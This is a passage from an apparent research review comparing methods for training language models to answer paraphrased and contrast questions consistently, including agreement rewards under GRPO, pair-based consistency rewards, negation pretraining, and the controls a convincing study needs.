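For datasets with short answers, the reward also includes accuracy, measured as the F1 score against the reference answer and weighted equally with agreement. A completely right answer therefore earns at least 1, however few other answers agree with it, and an answer that shares no words with the reference can't earn more than that, even if every other answer repeats it.

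### Results on short answers

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results before and after training with both rewards. Exact match requires the whole output to match the reference answer, while "answer included" accepts any output that contains it.

| Measure | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 56.0% → 77.0% | 37.0% → 45.0% |
| Answer included | 74.0% → 83.0% | 42.0% → 48.0% |
| Consistent pairs, own documents | 77.8% → 91.3% | 62.5% → 73.6% |
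| Consistent pairs, same documents | 88.5% → 93.0% | 71.9% → 88.2% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 21 points, but the share of outputs that contained the answer rose by only 9. Much of the exact-match gain probably came from shorter answers. On HotpotQA, the two gains were closer, at 8 and 6 points.

Con-RAG also did much better than supervised training on the same kind of paraphrases. Supervised training lowered exact match on TriviaQA to 24.0%, which the researchers attribute to its penalizing correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. However, the share of outputs that contained the answer also fell, from 74.0% to 29.0%, so the supervised model seems to have got many more questions wrong. Supervised training on correct answers wouldn't normally do that much damage, so this model is a weak baseline.

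A more useful comparison trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA with each reward separately and with both together.

| Reward | Exact match | Answer included | Consistent pairs, own documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding agreement alone raised the exact-match score by 9.5 points, compared with 12 points for rewarding accuracy. But the share of outputs that contained the answer rose by only one point, so the model seems mainly to have learned to give shorter answers. One-word answers are more likely to match one another than whole sentences are, which would explain why an agreement reward encourages them.

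With both rewards, the share of outputs containing the answer rose by 10 points, far more than the sum of the gains from each reward alone. The researchers suggest that an invented answer is unlikely to recur across different wordings and documents, so rewarding agreement favours answers with good evidence. That would not explain why the agreement reward alone helped so little on this measure. Another possibility is that the agreement reward gives GRPO something to compare when every sampled answer is wrong and the accuracy rewards are all zero.

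The paper reports no margins of error. Most accuracy scores in its main comparisons are whole percentages, as they would be on a test of 100 questions. If the tests were that small, the 21-point gain on TriviaQA would still be convincing, but the 8-point gain on HotpotQA would be much less certain.

### Long answers without an answer key

Questions that call for long answers can often be answered well in many ways, so the researchers trained on them using only the agreement reward. A language model judged whether the answers were correct. On Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, the share of consistent pairs rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while judged accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. On ELI5, a set of questions asking for simple explanations, consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78%.

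Neither change in accuracy is large enough to show much, because accuracy on Natural Questions ranged from 59% to 63% when the researchers varied how many answers they compared to compute the reward. But the results show that agreement can rise by 6 points or more without a clear gain in accuracy.

They also trained a model on Natural Questions with ordinary GRPO, rewarding each answer for its BLEU similarity to the reference. This model scored 52% on judged accuracy and 47.5% on consistency, compared with 59% and 59.3% for Con-RAG. They conclude that mutual agreement is a more effective training signal. But the ordinary GRPO model scored worse than the untrained model on both measures, so the result may only show that word overlap with a single reference is a poor measure of whether a long answer is correct.

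With no accuracy reward, a model could get the maximum reward by giving the same vague answer to every question. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty:

β × D_KL(trained model ‖ original model)

D_KL measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The paper sets β to 0.05 for long answers and to 0 for short ones. It advises choosing β by judged accuracy on separate questions, because a smaller penalty always allows a higher agreement reward. It also recommends watching for answers that share more words while becoming less accurate or less consistent in meaning. The paper gives no scores for long answers trained without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much the penalty helped.

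As another check for generic answers, they tested each model on the dataset it had not been trained on. On ELI5, the model trained on Natural Questions kept the original accuracy of 74%, and consistency rose from 62.8% to 69.5%. On Natural Questions, the model trained on ELI5 raised consistency from 53.2% to 56.8%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. A model that had learned one stock reply would have lost far more accuracy, though a milder drift towards vague answers could still produce these results.

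Rewarding shared words could also make answers look alike without making their content agree. To test this, the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. Word overlap between answers fell, but judged consistency on Natural Questions stayed about the same, at 60.1%, so the gain in consistency doesn't depend on rewarding identical wording. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization (2025)* instead rewards answers to equivalent prompts for containing similar amounts of information. This reward would not by itself prevent contradictions, since two conflicting answers can be equally informative.

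The Con-RAG paper acknowledges that its method can produce consistent wrong answers. It argues that these are better than wrong answers that also contradict one another, because the system is at least predictable, but it warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

### Rewarding a change when the answer should change

Like a majority vote, a reward for similar answers suits only paraphrases. For contrast pairs, the reward needs to account for whether the edit should change the answer.

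Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, designed a reward of this kind for true-or-false questions about images. If a question asks whether a boy is to the left of a cat, the correct answer reverses when the program mirrors the image, swaps "boy" and "cat" in the question, or replaces "left" with "right". Cropping the image around both of them leaves the answer unchanged. When several edits are combined, the program counts the reversals. The answers to the original and edited versions should differ if the count is odd and match if it is even. This check doesn't require the correct answer to either version.

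This reward penalizes a model that always says "true", but not one that consistently confuses left with right.

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but the consistency check applies to pairs of answers. Suppose the original and edited questions should have different answers, and a model answers the original "true, true, false, false" and the edited one "false, false, true, true". Pairing these in order gives four consistent pairs, even though the model is split evenly on both questions. Uscidda and colleagues instead choose the pairing with the fewest consistent pairs, which in this example has none. With eight answers to each question, a model that guesses at random earns an average reward of about 0.2 under this rule, compared with 0.5 when answers are paired at random.

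They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL separately on four tasks about left and right, depth, size and relative distance. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same edited images and questions with a reward for correct answers.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Consistency reward | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy reward | 76.4% | 79.6% |

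The consistency reward produced over 80% of the accuracy gain without using any correct answers. This is much better than Con-RAG's result with agreement alone, and brevity can't explain it because the answers are only "true" or "false". The starting models were right more than half the time, which may matter because this reward, like voting, tends to strengthen whichever answers are already more likely.

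The choice of pairing made a smaller difference. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 74.7% accuracy when answers were paired at random and 76.8% with the strict pairing. The consistency reward may be most useful when labels are unreliable. In a separate experiment that trained one model on all four tasks, the model reached 83.8% accuracy with the consistency reward. With the accuracy reward, it reached 86.5% when the labels were correct but only 82.6% when the researchers reversed 20% of them.

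### Rewarding a description of the change

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) also distinguishes edits that should change an answer from edits that shouldn't, but uses known answers. Each case is a small set of rules about what is permitted or forbidden. In one example, one rule forbids apprentices from entering an archive, and another, which takes priority, permits entry for an emergency rescue. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so she may enter. Removing the emergency makes entry forbidden, removing the priority leaves the conflict unresolved, and adding an irrelevant fact doesn't change the answer.

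The model reads the original case and an edited version, then writes one record of what changed. The record lists the type of edit, the answers before and after, and any changes to the supporting facts, supporting rules, and arguments for each side. A program computes the correct record from the rules. There are four types of edit. Reordering the case and adding irrelevant material should leave the outcome unchanged, while the other two types alter a decisive fact or the priority between rules.

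Zhang compared three rewards:

- exact: mainly rewards a completely correct record
- answer-only: rewards a correct description of how the answer changed
- partial credit: rewards each correct part, according to the type of edit

With partial credit, if an edit should change nothing, the model earns credit for reporting the same answer and leaving the other change fields empty. If the edit should have an effect, the model earns credit for reporting an effect. If the model were instead rewarded for giving the same answer after every edit, it could maximize the reward by always reporting no change.

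The table gives averages over three training runs of Qwen3-4B, all tested on 240 new pairs of cases.

| Measure | Exact | Answer-only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of edit | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Correct on whether the edit matters | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Correct change in the answer | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| All change fields correct | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| Sample sets with identical rewards | 44.2% | 31.7% | 10.8% |

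The answer-only reward made the model better at reporting how the answer changed, but also made it report changes where there were none. Partial credit improved this reporting almost as much, with little of that side effect. The last row suggests why partial credit worked better than the exact reward. With the exact reward, 44% of the sets of sampled records had identical rewards, usually because no record was completely right, so those sets gave GRPO no training signal. CC-LEARN's threshold has a similar weakness. Partial credit still hardly increased the share of records in which every change field was correct.

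The smaller Qwen3-1.7B identified the type of edit in 33.8% of cases when trained with the partial-credit reward and 24.2% with the exact reward. Guessing among the four types would give 25%. With partial credit, all 81 of its correct identifications were edits that should have an effect, and it identified none of the 120 that should change nothing. On cases with unfamiliar rule structures, it scored 25.8% with either reward.

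These experiments don't show whether the models would answer consistently if asked about the two cases separately. The model sees both versions at once and describes the difference, which makes an edit easier to notice. A model could learn to write accurate change records and still overlook the same edit when answering a question about one case alone.

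## Tests of whether the gains reflect better understanding

Group accuracy can rise after training for at least three reasons. The model may have become better at working out answers from the passage and the question, which is what "understanding" means here. It may only have learned to make its answers fit together. Or it may have picked up a habit that works on one dataset, as when Jiang and Zhai's model learned to read the order of people off an unshuffled list of names. These explanations predict different results on other measures:

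| Measure | Better understanding | Better agreement alone | A habit that fits one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | rises | stays flat or falls | rises |
| Shared errors | become rarer | become more common | become rarer |
| Unseen relations and wordings | accuracy rises there too | agreement may rise, but accuracy doesn't | no gain |

The prediction about shared errors follows from the formulas for pairs: at a fixed accuracy, R and D can only rise together.

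The results of the same training can fit different explanations on different data. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B for agreement and accuracy together, it gave conflicting answers to two wordings of a question less often on one set of chest X-rays, but became slightly less accurate. Assuming that each wording was right in half of the conflicts, the number of questions it got wrong in both wordings rose from roughly 14 to 25 of 158. On PadChest, a second set of chest X-rays, conflicts fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Under the same assumption, the share of questions with two wrong answers stayed near 27%, so the conflicts that disappeared were mostly replaced by two right answers.

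### ROPES: more right answers, no stronger tendency to pair them

Johnson and Marasović reanalysed Dua and colleagues' results on ROPES using relative consistency, which compares a model's group accuracy with what it would be if the model's right answers were scattered at random. All three versions of T5-large in the table scored 100% on this measure. The last column gives each version's group accuracy under random scattering over the 844 pairs.

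| Training | Accuracy | Group accuracy | Random scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 65.7% | 52.1% | 43.2% |
| with unlikelihood | 68.3% | 55.6% | 46.6% |
| with question-conditional loss | 76.6% | 64.7% | 58.7% |

Johnson and Marasović conclude that the added losses improved consistency in the right way, since accuracy and group accuracy rose and relative consistency did not fall. But relative consistency was already 100% with ordinary training, so it can't show whether joint training strengthened the tendency to get whole pairs right. There is also no sign of this in the gap between group accuracy and the level expected if correct answers were scattered at random, which was 8.9 points with ordinary training and 6.0 points with the question-conditional loss. However, higher accuracy also leaves less room for such a gap.

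The gain on ROPES came from more right answers, and the share of pairs with two wrong answers fell, as we would expect if the model understood better. The evidence on transfer is weaker, because accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on the test questions, which other people had written.

Johnson and Marasović's analysis of older contrast sets shows how a model that ignores the edits would score. A sentence parser got 55.3% of its items right but only 17.3% of its pairs, compared with about 31% if its correct answers had been scattered at random among the pairs, and its relative consistency was close to zero. A parser that gives the same analysis before and after an edit gets exactly one of the two right, which would produce such a result. A RoBERTa model tested on ROPES contrast sets had almost the same group accuracy, 17.6%, but only 40.1% accuracy, and its relative consistency was 97.8%. T5-large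 on ROPES did not resemble the parser even before joint training, so it had less of the fault that joint training is meant to fix.

### CONDAQA: small and mixed effects

Johnson and Marasović also trained two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2 on CONDAQA, with maximum likelihood, contrastive estimation, or a weighted sum of the two. The table covers pairs of an original passage and an edited one. Each cell gives accuracy, group accuracy and relative consistency, in percent.

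| Model and loss | Edit changes what is negated | Edit removes the negation |
|---|---|---|
| 770M, maximum likelihood | 66.8 / 42.9 / 17.1 | 67.1 / 42.3 / 10.1 |
| 770M, contrastive alone | 64.8 / 40.3 / 20.1 | 66.8 / 43.4 / 26.6 |
| 770M, equal weights | 66.3 / 42.9 / 30.4 | 68.1 / 44.4 / 19.4 |
| 770M, likelihood weighted 0.33 | 66.6 / 43.4 / 42.4 | 68.4 / 44.9 / 16.0 |
| 3B, maximum likelihood | 74.2 / 56.1 / 80.8 | 76.8 / 60.7 / 88.7 |
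| 3B, contrastive alone | 74.2 / 56.1 / 80.8 | 77.6 / 61.7 / 92.0 |
| 3B, equal weights | 74.2 / 56.1 / 80.8 | 77.0 / 60.7 / 88.7 |
| 3B, likelihood weighted 0.33 | 76.0 / 58.7 / 79.3 | 78.6 / 63.8 / 98.6 |

Group accuracy and relative consistency sometimes moved in opposite directions. For the smaller model on pairs with the negation removed, switching from contrastive estimation alone to equal weights raised group accuracy from 43.4% to 44.4% but lowered relative consistency from 26.6% to 19.4%. Johnson and Marasović call this a suboptimal way of improving consistency.

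The percentages correspond to 196 pairs, and the change looks better when expressed as counts. The model gave five more right answers, completed two more pairs and got both questions wrong in three fewer pairs. Relative consistency fell only because five more right answers, scattered at random, would have completed about three more pairs rather than two. Better understanding of single passages could produce this pattern without any special tendency to answer paired questions alike.

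A change in very few answers can also shift the scores a lot. On pairs where the edit changes what is negated, the smaller model answered both questions correctly in 84 pairs, whether it was trained with maximum likelihood or with equal weights. With equal weights it gave two fewer right answers overall, and its relative consistency rose from 17.1% to 30.4%. Johnson and Marasović suggest that the contrastive loss made the model unlearn some isolated right answers without losing any complete pairs, but a difference of two answers can easily be chance.

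The larger model did best with the lower weight on likelihood, which gave it seven more right answers on each kind of pair and five or six more complete pairs. Even this gain is small compared with the effect of model size. With maximum likelihood alone, going from 770 million to 3 billion parameters raised group accuracy by 13 and 18 points and relative consistency from under 20% to over 80%. Relative consistency can therefore rise a great deal without joint training.

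The formula for relative consistency assumes that all questions are equally hard, which affects the two datasets differently. Both questions in a ROPES pair concern the same background and situation, so a difficult situation could make a model fail both and push the score towards 100%. On CONDAQA, an edited passage may be harder than the original, which pushes the score down. If a model with a mean accuracy of 67% scored 75% on originals and 59% on edited passages, it would get both questions right by chance in about 1.3 fewer of the 196 pairs than the formula assumes. For the smaller model, one pair can change relative consistency by about ten points. Comparing losses on the same pairs is safer than asking whether a model is above or below chance, because question difficulty is then the same for every loss.

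### Training on the ordering test

Jiang and Zhai tested transfer directly by training Qwen3.5-9B on some relations and testing it on others. None of their supervised methods clearly helped on "in front of", with or without an added loss on disagreement. They also trained the model with GRPO on 600 orderings of 16 to 128 people or things, described with 19 relations such as "older than". None of the 19 used words for positions along a line, such as "in front of" or "left of".

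The paper reports R for the untrained model but not for the trained models, so the other shares below are calculated from its accuracy and agreement figures.

| Test and training | Mean accuracy | Both right (R) | One right (U) | Both wrong (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In front of": no training | 54% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| supervised, six other relations | 56% | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| supervised, pairs and disagreement loss | 55% | 34% | 42% | 24% |
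| GRPO, first seed | 78% | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| GRPO, second seed | 77% | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| Twelve unseen relations: no training | 61% | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| GRPO, first seed | 86% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| GRPO, second seed | 87% | 77% | 19% | 4% |

(A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.)

The GRPO results match all the predictions of better understanding. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on relations the model had not trained on, and the share of pairs with two wrong answers fell by about two-thirds or more. If GRPO had improved only the agreement between answers, that share would have grown.

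The comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised training. The supervised runs used only six relations, and their data and amount of training also differed. For these reasons, Jiang and Zhai warn against ranking the methods. A supervised run on the 19 relations used for reinforcement learning would be more informative.

Supervised training could have looked successful on a weaker measure, the gap in accuracy between the two wordings. In an earlier version of the test, it narrowed that gap for Qwen3.5-9B from 6.5 points to 0.6, but agreement between the model's answers fell from 64.6% to 57.2%. With the same training method, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy stayed at 74.7% and its agreement went from 74.0% to 73.2%.

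GRPO achieved its gains with a learning signal in only 28 of the 600 training steps in one run and 31 in the other. In most steps, the four sampled answers to each prompt were all the same, so their advantages were zero.

Measurements inside the model suggest why so few were enough. On lists of up to 32 names, the untrained model answered "yes" to over 90% of the "in front of" questions, but a simple classifier could recover the right answer almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. The model apparently had usable information that its bias towards "yes" concealed. After GRPO, the part of its output that depended on the right answer was about six times as strong, while the bias towards "yes" shrank only slightly on the original wording. Some of the apparent gain in understanding may therefore be better use of information the model already had.

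The improvement also has limits. For lists of 256, 512 and 1,024 names, the first GRPO model's agreement on "in front of" was below chance, with κ between −0.11 and −0.20. On short problems with invented direction words, the same model answered 90.5% correctly in the original wording but only 60.0% after rewording, although the prompt explained that "vorpward of" and "morpward of" are opposites. This drop shows that the model could not reliably apply a stated rule.

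Asking the same question twice shows how the remaining contradictions changed:

| "In front of" | Agreement, identical prompt | Agreement, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, first seed | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| GRPO, second seed | 89.2% | 67.3% |

Before training, the model contradicted itself on 35% of prompts repeated word for word, so most of its disagreement occurred even without rewording. After training, it answered identical prompts much more consistently, but the gap in contradiction rates between identical and reworded prompts grew from 7.5 points to over 20. GRPO seems to have removed much of the randomness while leaving many differences that depend on wording. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts, so they can't tell how random the answers to the reworded ones were.

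### What a reward for agreement added

Jiang and Zhai had intended their GRPO runs to reward agreement as well as accuracy. Each correct answer earned 1, and any answer could earn a bonus for matching the answers to other wordings more often than chance:

r = c + ½ max(0, a − [q² + (1 − q)²])

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, a is the share of answers to the other wordings that match it, and q is the share of "yes" answers across all wordings.

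The bonus had no effect, because GRPO compares an answer only with the others to the same prompt. Among these, all right answers get the same reward, and so do all wrong answers. The bonus is at most 0.25, which is too small to raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's. In the earlier example, where one answer in four was right, the right answer's advantage was +1.73. Raising its reward from 1 to 1.25 increases the mean and the standard deviation in proportion, so the advantage stays the same. The gains in the table above therefore came from rewarding correct answers to each prompt separately, which is not joint training.

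The same problem would arise in any GRPO experiment with two possible answers per question, comparison within each prompt, and an agreement reward too small to outweigh accuracy. Researchers could easily credit such a reward with gains it didn't cause.

To give the agreement reward a chance to work, Jiang and Zhai then compared all sixteen answers across a problem's four wordings and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They trained this version with and without the agreement reward, using two seeds for each. The table gives averages over the twelve unseen relations.

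| Seed and reward | Mean accuracy | Agreement | R | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed, accuracy only | 85.9% | 82.8% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| with agreement reward | 86.7% | 84.6% | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Second seed, accuracy only | 86.5% | 81.5% | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| with agreement reward | 86.9% | 81.7% | 78% | 18% | 4% |

The agreement reward raised agreement by 1.8 points with one seed and 0.2 with the other. Changing only the seed moved agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points across the GRPO recipes, so the experiment doesn't show a reliable benefit. The 95% interval for the 1.8-point gain is 1.4 to 2.3 points, but it reflects only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

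This is also a weak test of agreement rewards in general. The bonus changed the direction of the updates by only about 3 degrees on average. When the model's answers to a problem varied, the majority was almost always right, so rewarding agreement and rewarding accuracy pushed the model in the same direction. An agreement reward could matter more when correct answers are unavailable, as in some of the experiments described earlier. It could also matter more when the majority is wrong, but then it would do harm.

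### Negation training without question groups

Two studies raised group accuracy on CONDAQA by giving models extra training on negation before ordinary training on the dataset. Neither used a loss that links the questions in a group.

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, built two tasks from Wikipedia text. In one, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the other, it judges whether a second sentence follows the first. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the sentence "It didn't display any images" is a correct continuation, and "It displayed some images" is a false one. Rules create the false continuations by adding or removing a negation. Rezaei and Blanco trained the models on 500,000 or a million examples.

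The table gives scores on CONDAQA's test set after ordinary training on the dataset, with group accuracy over all four versions of the passage.

| Model | Accuracy: no practice → best of three versions | Group accuracy: no practice → range with practice |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% → 47.8% | 3.4% → 2.7–3.6% |
| BERT-large | 48.5% → 51.9% | 3.6% → 4.9–11.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% → 57.3% | 2.4% → 15.6–17.6% |
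| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% → 68.3% | 29.6% → 33.5–34.8% |

RoBERTa-base shows the kind of improvement that joint training is supposed to bring. Taking the original passages with the versions that remove the negation, Rezaei and Blanco's figures imply the following approximate changes after practice with the continuation task:

| RoBERTa-base | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 11% | 72% | 17% |
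| With practice | 35% | 48% | 17% |

Removing the negation from a question usually changes the answer, so a model that ignores the edit gets exactly one of the two questions right in most pairs. This was the model's pattern before the joint training. After training, the share of such pairs fell by 24 percentage points, and nearly all of the pairs that changed became pairs with two right answers. If the model had only learned to make its answers agree, the change would have been split between pairs with two right answers and pairs with two wrong ones.

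Tan and Blanco also trained models to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation, but with 214 different negation cues. They compared training on affixes (as in "uncomfortable"), single words, and phrases such as "no longer". RoBERTa-large's group accuracy on CONDAQA rose from 12.7% to 33.4% after training on affixes, and to between 29.1% and 30.7% with the other sets. BERT-large rose from 2.2% to at most 6.7%. Llama-3.2-3B, which was not trained on CONDAQA, rose only from 14.8% to at most 15.3%.

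RoBERTa-large's gain of more than 20 points looks less impressive beside the 2025 study, where the same model reached 29.6% without any practice, only 3.8 points below Tan and Blanco's best result. The two scores without practice differ by 17 points, much more than the 4 or 5 points that Rezaei and Blanco gained with RoBERTa-large. Differences in the training setup or an unlucky run could explain the lower of the two.

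Tan and Blanco's control also suggests that not all of the gain came from negation. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows another, using sentences without negation. This general training raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 54.1% to 63.9%, compared with 68.0% after training with affixes. General training therefore produced about 70% of the gain in accuracy, though the paper gives no group accuracy for the control. Tan and Blanco conclude that general training substantially degrades performance, which is true of the Llama models but not of RoBERTa-large.

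After training with affixes, RoBERTa-large did better on one other negation test but worse on another. Its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.4% on NevIR, where the model picks which of two documents answers a query, but fell from 64.4% to 61.7% on ScoNe-NLI, where it judges whether one statement follows from another.

These results show that a model can get many more whole groups right without a loss that scores the related questions jointly. Question groups may still be useful, because these models already trained on contrasting examples. CONDAQA's training data contains edited versions of the same passages, and Rezaei and Blanco's continuation task contrasts a sentence with its negated form. Adding a contrastive loss after the negation practice could show whether joint scoring helps further.

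### Controls for a convincing study

To show that joint training itself improves understanding, a study needs five controls:

- The same questions, trained separately. On HotpotQA, adding reversed questions accounted for most of the gain in group accuracy before any change to the loss.
- Equal training. Extra steps can help by themselves, as general practice apparently helped RoBERTa-large.
- Several seeds, so that readers can compare the gain with the variation between runs.
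- A count of shared errors. Across 23,170 tests of two current models, Zhang and colleagues found that 5.24% of the results were highly consistent but wrong. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. The models also shared 159 of these errors, compared with about 45 expected if they failed independently, so checking one model against another would miss many of them.
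- Relations and wordings that the training data does not include, to rule out habits learned from the rules that generated it.

The studies that compare losses on the same data meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Study | Same questions separately | Equal training | Several seeds | Shared errors | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dua and colleagues, ROPES | yes | partly: further ordinary training did not help | single scores | can be calculated | no, but new question writers |
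| Johnson and Marasović, CONDAQA | yes | not stated | single scores | can be calculated | no |
| Jiang and Zhai, supervised | yes | same pool of examples | one | can be calculated | yes |
| Jiang and Zhai, GRPO with and without agreement reward | yes | yes, 600 steps | two | can be calculated | yes |

Other experiments include some of these controls. Ye and colleagues rewarded the same six questions separately, and Hejabi and colleagues tested unseen templates and datasets. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* compares rewards for accuracy and agreement, separately and together. The negation studies have no joint loss to compare, but Tan and Blanco's general practice uses the same amount of text as the negation practice.

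Jiang and Zhai's comparison of GRPO rewards comes closest to meeting every requirement, but it used only two seeds. Its reworded problems also always keep the same answer, so it can't show whether joint training helps a model change its answer when a question or passage changes, as Dua and colleagues' method was meant to do.

A study also needs enough question groups. Jiang and Zhai calculate that 1,800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in agreement of about 3.7 points between two models. Scaled to the 196 pairs in Johnson and Marasović's CONDAQA comparison, the smallest detectable difference would be about 11 points. Changing the loss function in that comparison never moved group accuracy by as much as 6 points.
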